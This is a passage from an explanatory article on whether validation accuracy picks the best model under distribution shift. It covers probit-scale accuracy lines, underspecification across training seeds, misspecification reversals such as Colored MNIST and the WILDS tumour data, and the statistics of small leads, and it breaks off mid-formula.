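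The lines are straighter after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large a step as going from 50% to 51%.

Take an invented line:

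probit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(validation accuracy) − 0.6

A model with 90% validation accuracy has a probit of 1.28. The line gives 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55, which is a shifted accuracy of about 71%. For a model with 95% validation accuracy, the probit is 1.64 and the line gives 0.88, which is a shifted accuracy of about 81%. The second model's lead grows from 5 points to about 10, even though the slope is below 1, because the same increase in probit raises accuracy more around 75% than around 93%.

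Models that lie exactly on a line with a positive slope rank in the same order in validation and under the shift. With such a line, only scatter around it can make the best model in validation the wrong choice.

### Shifts without a clear line

On the WILDS tumour data, where the test images come from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% validation accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it but didn't remove it.

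One possible cause of the scatter is clustering, since patches of tissue from the same slide look alike. To explore this, Miller and colleagues filled a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures. The scatter grew far more than when they did the same to the training set.

Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 also weakened the linear relationship between validation accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel (isotropic Gaussian noise), R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, so that its pixels varied together as those of real pictures do. Their mathematical model of two normally distributed classes had predicted such a difference. Independent noise adds variation in directions where real pictures hardly vary, and models can differ in how much they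 rely on those directions without differing in validation accuracy.

### Why would models fall on a line?

Recht and colleagues offer a simple illustration. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a point. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

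accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test is a linear function of accuracy on the other. The invented line above would result if the mean difficulty rose by about 0.94 and its standard deviation rose from 1 to about 1.21. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), derives a line from the even simpler assumption that two test sets mix the same easy and hard images in different proportions.

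In these illustrations, the same pictures are hard for every model. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replace that assumption with two measurable conditions.

A stronger model rarely fails where a weaker one succeeds. Among 66 ImageNet models, the share of pictures that only the weaker model got right was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The models' mistakes would have overlapped much less if they had been independent.

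The second condition is that, for any three models, the shift must not change too much the probability of any of the six patterns of answers in which some models are right and others are wrong. Between ImageNet and its rebuilt version, no such pattern's probability rose by more than 38% plus 0.8 percentage points, or fell by more than 31% plus 0.5 percentage points. The probabilities of the other two patterns, all three right and all three wrong, can change freely because they affect all three accuracies equally.

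A pair of models shows how this bears on selection. The stronger model's lead equals the share of examples that only it gets right minus the share that only the weaker one gets right. Suppose these shares are 12% and 2%, a lead of 10 points. If the first falls by 31% and the second rises by 38%, they become 8.3% and 2.8%, and the stronger model still leads. If they start at 5% and 3%, the same changes give 3.5% and 4.1%, and the lead is gone. (The small fixed allowances don't change either outcome.)

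Neither condition alone guarantees that the models fall on a line. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make their mistakes independently. A shift no larger than the one measured for ImageNet changes these accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first two models swap ranks. In another example, each stronger model gets everything right that the weaker ones do, but a larger shift changes 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%. The models are now far from a line, but the best model in validation still ties for the best, because a stronger model can't score lower than a weaker one as long as it still succeeds wherever the weaker one does.

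The first condition is most likely to fail when a candidate has learned from different data than the others and makes different mistakes. The second fails when a shift makes a formerly rare kind of example common, especially one that separates the models. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. On CIFAR-10, some rare patterns became more than twice as common in the rebuilt test set. That change is too large for a useful guarantee, yet the models' accuracies on the two test sets still fell near a line. Mania and Sra don't know why different models make such similar mistakes, but the overlap has practical uses, such as estimating accuracy on unlabeled data from how often models agree.

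### More tasks, more patterns

The studies so far cover a modest number of shifts, and several of those were mild. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, used 36 image datasets to form 172 pairs of training and shifted data. They took networks of nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the new task. This gave more than 31,000 networks. Their plots of validation against shifted accuracy show four typical patterns:

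- On some pairs, the models follow a rising line, and the validation winner is a good choice.
- On others, they form a vertical line. Nearly all of them do equally well in validation, often with close to 100% accuracy, but they differ under the shift.
- Sometimes the line is horizontal and close to zero, because no model carries anything useful over to the shifted data. Regret is then small, but only because every choice is bad.
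- The rest form a cloud, in which validation accuracy has almost no relation to shifted accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw accuracy on shifted data fall as validation accuracy rose, so they conclude that maximising validation accuracy is still a good strategy. Critics reply that such studies sampled too narrow a range of models to find this pattern. Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy is a sensible default when nothing else is known. But it is little better than picking at random when models with similar validation accuracy differ widely under the shift (the vertical pattern) or when the two accuracies are unrelated (the cloud pattern). In these cases, the chosen model can be much less accurate on the shifted data than the best one available.

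Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of networks looked largely random from one pair of datasets to another. This suggests that the vertical pattern doesn't arise only because the validation data are too easy to separate good networks from bad. If it did, the same networks should do best under every shift.

Averaging over many shifts hides this. On average, the DeiT architecture had the lowest error both in validation (10.1%) and on shifted data (36.4%), while DenseNet had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). Across the nine architectures, the rank correlation between average validation error and average error on shifted data is about 0.99. ViT-B had the smallest performance drop but only the third-lowest error on shifted data. A developer usually faces one particular shift, though, and the average doesn't show which of the four patterns it will follow.

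Validation error predicted error under the shift better than any other measure that Wenzel and colleagues could compute from a single dataset. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images also correlated with error under the shift, but added little to the prediction once validation error was known.

### Close rivals

Even when R² is very high, validation accuracy can be an unreliable way to choose among the top candidates. Suppose models scatter around the invented line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, which is about 1.4 points of accuracy near 81%. R² is about 0.98 if their validation accuracies are spread evenly on that scale from 60% to 95%, but only about 0.18 if they are spread from 94% to 95%, with the same line and scatter. Under the shift, a model with 95% validation accuracy beats one with 94% about 87% of the time, but it beats one with 94.8% only about 60% of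 the time.

The regret from a wrong choice may still be small. If every model lies within r points of a rising line, regret is at most 2r, because the chosen model can be at most r points below the line and another model at most r points above it. Mania and Sra report that the 66 ImageNet models deviate from the probit line by at most about one point, so the regret could not have exceeded about 2 points.

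Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied models that were much more alike. They tested 3,000 vision transformers, a type of image network, on eight shifted datasets derived from ImageNet. Training so many networks separately would have taken too much compute, so they extracted 1,000 from each of three large networks and reused the large networks' weights.

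Rank transfer was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in reversed order. The correlation between validation and shifted accuracy was highest on ImageNet-P, which alters pictures only slightly. It was relatively low under the other seven shifts, which include heavier corruptions, sketches, pictures with altered textures and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. The architectures with the best validation accuracy for their size were generally not the best under a shift.

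This doesn't necessarily contradict Miller and colleagues' results, because the two pools of networks are very different. Validation accuracy in the three families of transformers ranged over only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points, while their shifted accuracy ranged over 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points on average. With so little spread in validation accuracy, correlations would be low even if all 3,000 networks lay near a line that holds over a wider range of accuracies. On the corrupted images, the range of shifted accuracy widened as the corruption became more severe, so the choice of architecture mattered more where validation accuracy was a weak predictor.

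Choosing by size would not have solved the problem. The correlation (τ) between the number of weights and validation accuracy was 0.46. The correlation between the number of weights and shifted accuracy was 0.59 on the photographs selected to fool classifiers, 0.43 on sketches, 0.27 on corrupted images, and −0.08 on ImageNet-D, a collection of difficult pictures made by an image generator.

### Models above the line

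A model lies above the line if its accuracy on shifted data is higher than the line predicts from its validation accuracy. The difference is called effective robustness. Most models with effective robustness were trained on data beyond the task's own training set.

Miller and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that a shift has much the same effect on all models that learn only from the training distribution, because those models have no information about the direction of the shift. Broader data may already contain examples of the change. A network trained on images of animals from many angles may do better on images from a new camera trap than one trained only on images from the training cameras.

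Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. On the camera-trap photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. On satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, pretraining raised both accuracies, but the fine-tuned networks lay on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining helps less on satellite images because they all share an overhead view. Training on more data isn't enough either. Mania and Sra noted in early 2021 that CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, was the only model with clearly better robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set, although several others had also been trained on larger datasets.

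Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, whose classes ImageNet also covers, without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lay above the usual line and closer to equal accuracy on the old and rebuilt tests, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the CIFAR-10 training data. They still did worse on the rebuilt test. People do about equally well on both tests, so the remaining drop seems to come from pictures that are harder for current networks but not for people.

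A pool that mixes networks trained from scratch with broadly pretrained ones can have more than one line, and the validation winner may be on the lower one. Suppose a network trained from scratch follows the invented line and has 95% validation accuracy, which gives 81% under the shift. A broadly pretrained network has 92% validation accuracy but follows a line with an intercept of −0.2 instead of −0.6, which gives 86%. Choosing by validation accuracy then selects the model that is about 5 points worse under the shift, even though each line perfectly preserves the order of its own models. A developer with such a pool should compare models within each group first and look for separate evidence before choosing between the groups.

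Today's vision-language models all learned from broad data, so it is harder to define a shift for them, and the evidence covers far fewer models. *OODBench* (2026) includes results for GPT-4o and Gemini. When told to reason step by step, Gemini led GPT-4o by 92.7% to 70.8% on ordinary images and by 68.6% to 62.7% on one set of shifted images. Without that instruction, Gemini led by 2 points on the same shifted set and trailed by 2 on another. On a larger set of the second kind, the two were nearly tied. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but here the large lead shrank without reversing, while the small leads varied between sets.

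*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models on three benchmarks and scores how faithfully the steps of each model's reasoning reflect the images. In every pair of models with accuracies within a point of each other, the one with the better faithfulness score lost 4–7% less under the shift. If those are percentage points, that model always did better on the shifted data, even when it had been slightly behind in validation. Eight models are too few to show that the score would work for choosing models elsewhere, but the gaps are several times larger than the accuracy differences a developer would have used to choose.

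## Why do models with equal validation scores behave differently under a shift?

Training and validation data determine fairly well how a model handles similar inputs, but often not how it handles different ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance, and the validation score doesn't show how that model will behave under a shift.

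In an underspecified problem, a model with a top validation score may also handle the shift well, but the procedure provides no basis for choosing it over other models that score as well. This differs from misspecification, in which a better validation score comes with worse results under the shift.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

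dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people each infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the susceptible fraction S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately.

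Suppose infections in a city of a million people grow by 5% a day. One explanation is that people stay infectious for 20 days and β is 0.10. Another is that they stay infectious for one day and β is 1.05. Starting from one case, both versions reach about 50 infected people after 78 days, and the two counts differ by about one person. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), and the share of the population infected at that moment is

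1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

The first version, with βD = 2, peaks at about 153,000 people infected at once, while the second, with βD = 1.05, peaks at about 1,150.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from this same model, so the correct pair of values was among the possible fits. The pair they got depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of D. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly have helped, because they mainly improve the estimate of the growth rate. Later counts would distinguish the two versions, and so would a study of how long patients stay infectious. Epidemiologists use outside evidence of this kind in the models that inform policy.

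### Interchangeable features

Genetic risk scores have the same problem with real data. Each score is a linear formula that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, so researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. The score that used a standard tool's selection was slightly more accurate than the others on the British group but no more accurate on the non-British group.

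A genetic variant that doesn't affect eye pressure still predicts it well as long as it occurs together with the one that does, but the two may occur together less often in another population. Similarly, an image classifier can use either an object or its background when both predict the label equally well in the training photographs.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the degree of underspecification for two-class tasks. Let H be the set of all models that an architecture can represent, and let H′ be its largest subset whose members all have low training and validation loss but make different predictions on shifted data. The degree is the volume of H′ divided by the volume of H. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because with only two possible labels, at least two of any three models must agree on each input. Still, it supports the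 paper's conclusion that validation performance can't identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions. One such assumption is that models fall on a rising line when performance on shifted data is plotted against validation performance, which is reasonable only for some shifts.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network with random, untrained weights in its first layer. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same error on ordinary data, but for either one, a small shift of the inputs exists that triples its error and hardly affects the other. The researchers designed this shift to hurt one particular network, so the result doesn't show how often natural shifts do the same.

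### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practical networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuning 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images. Copies of the same network differed in little but the seed. They tested the copies on ObjectNet and on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

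| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted ones. If the two are unrelated and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images would on average be about 5 points more accurate on them than the copy chosen by validation score. This gap would be much smaller under the milder shifts. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied between copies, so better pretraining did not remove the problem. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and the size of the effect may differ in current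 ones.

Some of the variation between seeds comes from the limited number of test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separates this part from real differences in accuracy. In one experiment, 60,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings differed in test accuracy by up to 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was due to chance.

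To estimate how much accuracy really varies between seeds, Jordan subtracts the variance that would arise if each network's errors on different images were independent:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of the measured error rate − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ]

n is the number of test images, and vᵢ is the variance between training runs of the error on image i (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if it is right). For 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary images, 0.07 on the rebuilt test set and 0.26 on sketches. The copies were almost equally good in validation but really differed under the larger shift. Jordan doesn't know why the shift has this effect.

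The pattern also appeared in a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from training. The copies' AUC, the probability that a network ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation was statistically significant even after allowing for the smaller sample (p = 0.007). Two of the copies estimated the probability of disease about equally reliably on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

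### A hundred copies of BERT

The variation can be much larger in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the MNLI dataset. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

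The shifted test, HANS, targets shortcuts that work on most of MNLI. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of its words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly predict that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Sentence pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
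| HANS, same words, shortcut right | 93 | 98 | 96 |
| HANS, same words, shortcut wrong | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Of these: passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best copies were not good at this. A copy could also improve its score in the third row by answering "not implied" more often. But every copy accepted at least 93% of the pairs in which the first sentence did imply the second, so the better copies had probably learned some grammar. All the copies failed on passive sentences, which shows that a shift can cause a large drop in accuracy without making models differ more. The scores spread out only where the copies had learned different rules.

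McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are about equally good, and that small random choices decide which one a copy reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and the copies that failed on them lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

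D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, using five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs for each. The rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, compared with about 0.4 for accuracy on sentences with spelling errors. Validation accuracy therefore predicted performance better under some shifts than others. The pretraining seed also affected the results, so fine-tuning one downloaded model many times misses part of the variation. Scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that avoids one shortcut may still rely on another.

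In some cases, most seeds succeed and a few fail badly. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. Their best network was a vision transformer with CLIP pretraining, fine-tuned on pairs of random squiggles. Four of its five seeds were nearly perfect on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but the fifth did much worse on all three. For a second type of network, two of five seeds did much worse. Only the order of the training examples differed between seeds. The main results are medians over the five seeds, which don't show these failures, but they are reported separately.

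### Why was the spread in WILDS no wider?

Koh and colleagues mostly did not find this pattern in WILDS. The standard deviation across training runs averaged 2.0 points on data from the training distribution and 2.6 points on shifted data. These averages leave out two datasets whose shifted scores depend on small subgroups and so would vary more anyway.

Koh and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test separately. One is that WILDS training data come from several sources, so training discourages solutions that work for only one. The other is that they used shifted validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which may have filtered out some of the worse models.

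The type of shift probably matters too. HANS collects examples where a particular shortcut fails, so it separates models that use the shortcut from those that don't. New cameras or later satellite photographs bring many small changes at once, and a model that does worse on some images may do better on others. D'Amour and colleagues' networks, trained from different seeds, also differed little on ObjectNet's new photographs.

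The WILDS average also includes tumour classifiers that already varied widely on the training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, against 6.4 at the new hospital. Luck in which images end up in the test set can't easily explain variation this large. For two-class tasks, Jordan derives the formula √(error rate/(2n)) for the standard deviation that luck alone produces, where n is the number of test images. The formula assumes that the retrained networks are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, of the images that 70% of the networks call tumours, 70% really are tumours. With an error rate of 6.8% and 1,000 independent images, it gives only 0.6 points. Training on the tumour data was evidently unstable even without a shift.

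Rare failures are also easy to miss with few runs, and Koh and colleagues used only three runs for some datasets. If one seed in five fails, all three runs will succeed about half the time.

This comparison covers only the size of the spread, which is its main limitation for model selection. Validation scores and scores on shifted data can both have a standard deviation of 2 points and still be unrelated.

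### How large a lead is convincing?

If retraining changes a network's score, a small lead may reflect the seed more than the training method. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculate what this means for medical imaging. One of their tasks is segmentation, in which a network outlines something such as a tumour. The Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with the reference outline, from 0 to 1. When two methods, A and B, segment images from the same n patients, the usual standard error of the difference in their mean scores is

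SE = √((s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B) / n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the scores across patients and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Sanchez and colleagues add the variance between seeds, δ_A² + δ_B², under the square root. More patients reduce the original part but not the added one.

The figures below show the smallest lead at which the probability that the other method is really better falls to 5%. The calculation uses s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and a seed standard deviation of 0.01, or one point on a 100-point scale.

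| Test patients | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

Even with unlimited patients, a method with a one-point lead would have a 24% chance of being the worse one. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead must be larger than about 3 points to be convincing.

That may be too strict for data from the training distribution. Their estimate of seed variation comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the apparent variation could be luck with those cases. By Jordan's formula, luck alone would give a two-class classifier with a 10% error rate a standard deviation of 2.2 points on 100 cases. Adding an estimate from so few cases to the usual standard error would count some of the noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets.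 But under a shift, seed variation can be real and larger than one point, as it was for ResNet-50 on pixelated images.

Training each method with several seeds and comparing the averages divides the added variance by the number of seeds. With a seed standard deviation of one point and plenty of test data, six seeds per method are enough for a one-point lead to meet the same 5% standard. With the standard deviation of 2.4 points found for pixelated images, each method needs 32 seeds.

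### Choosing a training method or a finished network

D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating a stress-test result as applying only to the trained network tested, because another seed might give a different result. They trained five BERT models that differed only in the pretraining seed and scored them on a test of social stereotypes. The scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. A developer comparing training methods should therefore use many seeds and look at the worst results as well as the average.

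A developer choosing a finished network needs to test that network itself on shifted data, because good results from other seeds don't guarantee that it will do well. With Tartaglini and colleagues' best method, one seed in five gave a poor network. Retraining the chosen network on the combined training and validation data, a common last step, produces a new network that also has to be tested on shifted data.

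Training many seeds and keeping the one with the best validation score usually gains almost nothing, as Jordan showed by splitting the test set. Fine-tuning large BERT models was an exception because it was so unstable that some runs really were better. Picking the best seed on shifted data can really improve performance, but it may not help with other shifts, because scores on different stress tests are only weakly related.

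Another option is to average the predictions of several networks. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, traces this idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit the data equally well. Averaging makes results more stable and often improves accuracy. But if the networks differ greatly on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best single network.

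A developer who knows which features a model should ignore can also train it to ignore them. D'Amour and colleagues studied networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded times of day in the test data, the networks' performance fell and varied more between copies. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well in validation.

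## When does higher validation accuracy mean worse results under a shift?

A model can gain validation accuracy from a feature that stops being reliable under the shift. The more it relies on that feature, the higher its validation accuracy and the lower its accuracy on the shifted data. Choosing models by validation accuracy then favours those that do worse under the shift. This problem is called misspecification. It differs from underspecification, where validation accuracy doesn't separate the good models from the bad ones and the choice between them is left to chance.

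### Shape and colour

Colored MNIST, a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digits, makes the reversal easy to calculate. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that goes by the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colours. The colour matches the label (flipped or not) 85% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time under the shift.

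Suppose a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share w of the inputs and shape on the rest. Its accuracies, in percent, are

validation = 75(1 − w) + 85w = 75 + 10w

shifted = 75(1 − w) + 10w = 75 − 65w

Accuracy under the shift falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in validation. If the pool contains models with different values of w, from 0 to 1, rank transfer is −1. The model with the highest validation accuracy uses only colour and scores 85% in validation but 10% under the shift, far worse than guessing. The model that uses only shape scores 75% on both, so the regret is 65 points.

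More training data would not help, because following colour is the best strategy on the training distribution. Shape and colour point to different answers on 32.5% of the training inputs, and colour is right on about two thirds of those. Under the shift, they disagree on 70% of inputs, and colour is right on fewer than 4% of those. The share of inputs that only the shape model gets right rises from 11% to 68%, a far larger change than any Mania and Sra measured between ImageNet and its rebuilt version.

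The ranking can reverse even when colour still predicts the label better than guessing. If colour matches the label q% of the time under the shift, shifted accuracy is 75 + (q − 75)w, so the ranking reverses when q is below 75. For example, it reverses at q = 60 but holds at q = 80.

The reversal also depends on the label noise. With only 10% of the labels flipped, shape would predict the label correctly 90% of the time, so validation accuracy would be 90 − 5w and shifted accuracy 90 − 80w. A model that relied on colour would lose even more accuracy under the shift, but choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy would now give the best one. The reversal happens only if colour predicts the label better than shape in training and worse under the shift.

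Trained networks also rely too heavily on colour. The training data usually come from two sources, in which colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. Baseline methods in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reach high accuracy on both sources but poor accuracy on the shifted source.

### A reversal in tumour images

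Colored MNIST is an artificial worst case. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines whether real data behave the same way, starting with Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour dataset. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a network could pick up spurious features in this dataset from how each hospital stains or collects its samples.

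Teney and colleagues started with ten DenseNet-121 image networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on the tumour data, each with a different seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, starting from random weights, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). They used ten retraining seeds for each combination of network and number of epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

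For any one copy of the network, the retraining seed made little difference, but when the number of epochs varied, classifiers with higher validation accuracy did worse at the new hospital. This held for nearly all ten copies. The classifiers differed by only a few points, though, so choosing the wrong number of epochs would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

To get a wider range of classifiers, the researchers trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features:

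loss = classification loss + 10 × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the set of features that the fixed layers compute from an image, and gᵢ(h) is the highest class score that classifier i gives. Its gradient, ∇gᵢ(h), shows which features affect that score most. The sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers, and is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features.

Some of these classifiers had lower validation accuracy than the ordinary ones but did better at the new hospital. Across the whole set, as validation accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. A developer wouldn't normally have these classifiers to choose from, so they mainly show that the fixed features allowed a better solution than ordinary training found. Choosing among the ordinary classifiers is closer to a real selection problem, because developers often choose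 among checkpoints from one run.

Methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten this experiment's best accuracies both in validation and at the new hospital, so the trade-off isn't inherent to the dataset either.

### How earlier studies could miss it

Choosing the right copy of the network would have mattered more than choosing the right epoch, because scores varied much more between copies than between epochs. On data from a second unfamiliar hospital, the ordinary classifiers built on one copy scored around 80%, and those built on another scored around 88%.

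These differences can also hide the falling lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one classifier from copy A scores 96% in validation and 82% under the shift, and another scores 97% and 81%. Two classifiers from copy B score 96% and 89%, and 97% and 88%. The correlation is −1 within each copy but only −0.14 over all four classifiers.

Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together, keeping only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs, and got a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues reported some similar lines instead of falling ones. Fixing the number of epochs removed the variation that produced the falling lines.

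Teney and colleagues make a similar objection to Spawrious, a benchmark of images with controlled spurious features. Its makers tuned every method for the highest validation accuracy and then reported no correlation, positive or negative, between validation accuracy and accuracy under the shift. All their models scored 98–99% in validation, so there was hardly any variation in which to detect a correlation.

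The objection is sound, but those studies are still of some use to a developer. Someone who trains several architectures to convergence and compares the results has a pool of models much like theirs, and a trade-off may well not show up in it. The risk is greater when the candidates include many checkpoints, or training methods that deliberately give up some validation accuracy to avoid a spurious feature. Choosing by validation score would discard the models these methods are meant to produce.

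### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then trained standard networks on five other datasets, using both the ordinary method and several common adjustments, such as balancing the classes. They used ten seeds and recorded accuracy on the validation data and the shifted data after every epoch. On four of the five datasets, higher validation accuracy sometimes went with lower accuracy under the shift.

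| Task | Shifted score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sort research abstracts into 172 categories | Accuracy in a different period | Clear trade-off |
| Classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds | Accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background | Clear trade-off |
| Detect toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst combination of label and topic | Clear after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal after training only the last layer |
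| Classify yearbook portraits as male or female | Accuracy in a different period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Predict hospital readmission | Performance in a different period | Mostly positive |

The evidence from the bird and comment datasets is weaker than it looks. The bird pictures are synthetic, and the link between bird and background is deliberately reversed in the test. The results on both datasets also compare average accuracy in validation with worst-group accuracy under the shift. A method that gives more weight to rare groups can raise worst-group accuracy and lower average accuracy even if the data don't change.

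The research abstracts are a more natural case. Part of the trade-off there may come from changes in how common each category is. Such changes alone can reverse a ranking. One of the methods compared adjusts for this kind of shift.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on how severe the shift is. In their ordering, which they call informal, mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical line or a cloud, and still larger ones a falling line, until the shift is so severe that no model does well. The ordering holds for a single factor in Colored MNIST, where the line flattens and then turns downward as q falls. But a large shift in something unrelated to the spurious feature, such as stroke thickness, could lower every model's accuracy without reversing the models' order. Teney and colleagues also say it is hard to estimate how often reversals occur, and five datasets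 that researchers already used to study shifts can't settle that.

### Memorising wrong labels

Label noise can also cause a reversal when a large network memorises wrong labels. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied models that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. A few signal features determine the true label. The remaining nuisance features have nothing to do with it. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal features alone. The theorem has three conditions:

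- The classifier uses m nuisance features, and the size of each of their weights is between τ and M.
- On average, the shift pushes these features in the direction that lowers the total. The strength of this push is at least γ.
- The totals for positive predictions are small, at most τγm, so the push can overturn them.

If C is the largest total and σ measures how much the shift varies randomly, the shift overturns a positive prediction with a probability of at least

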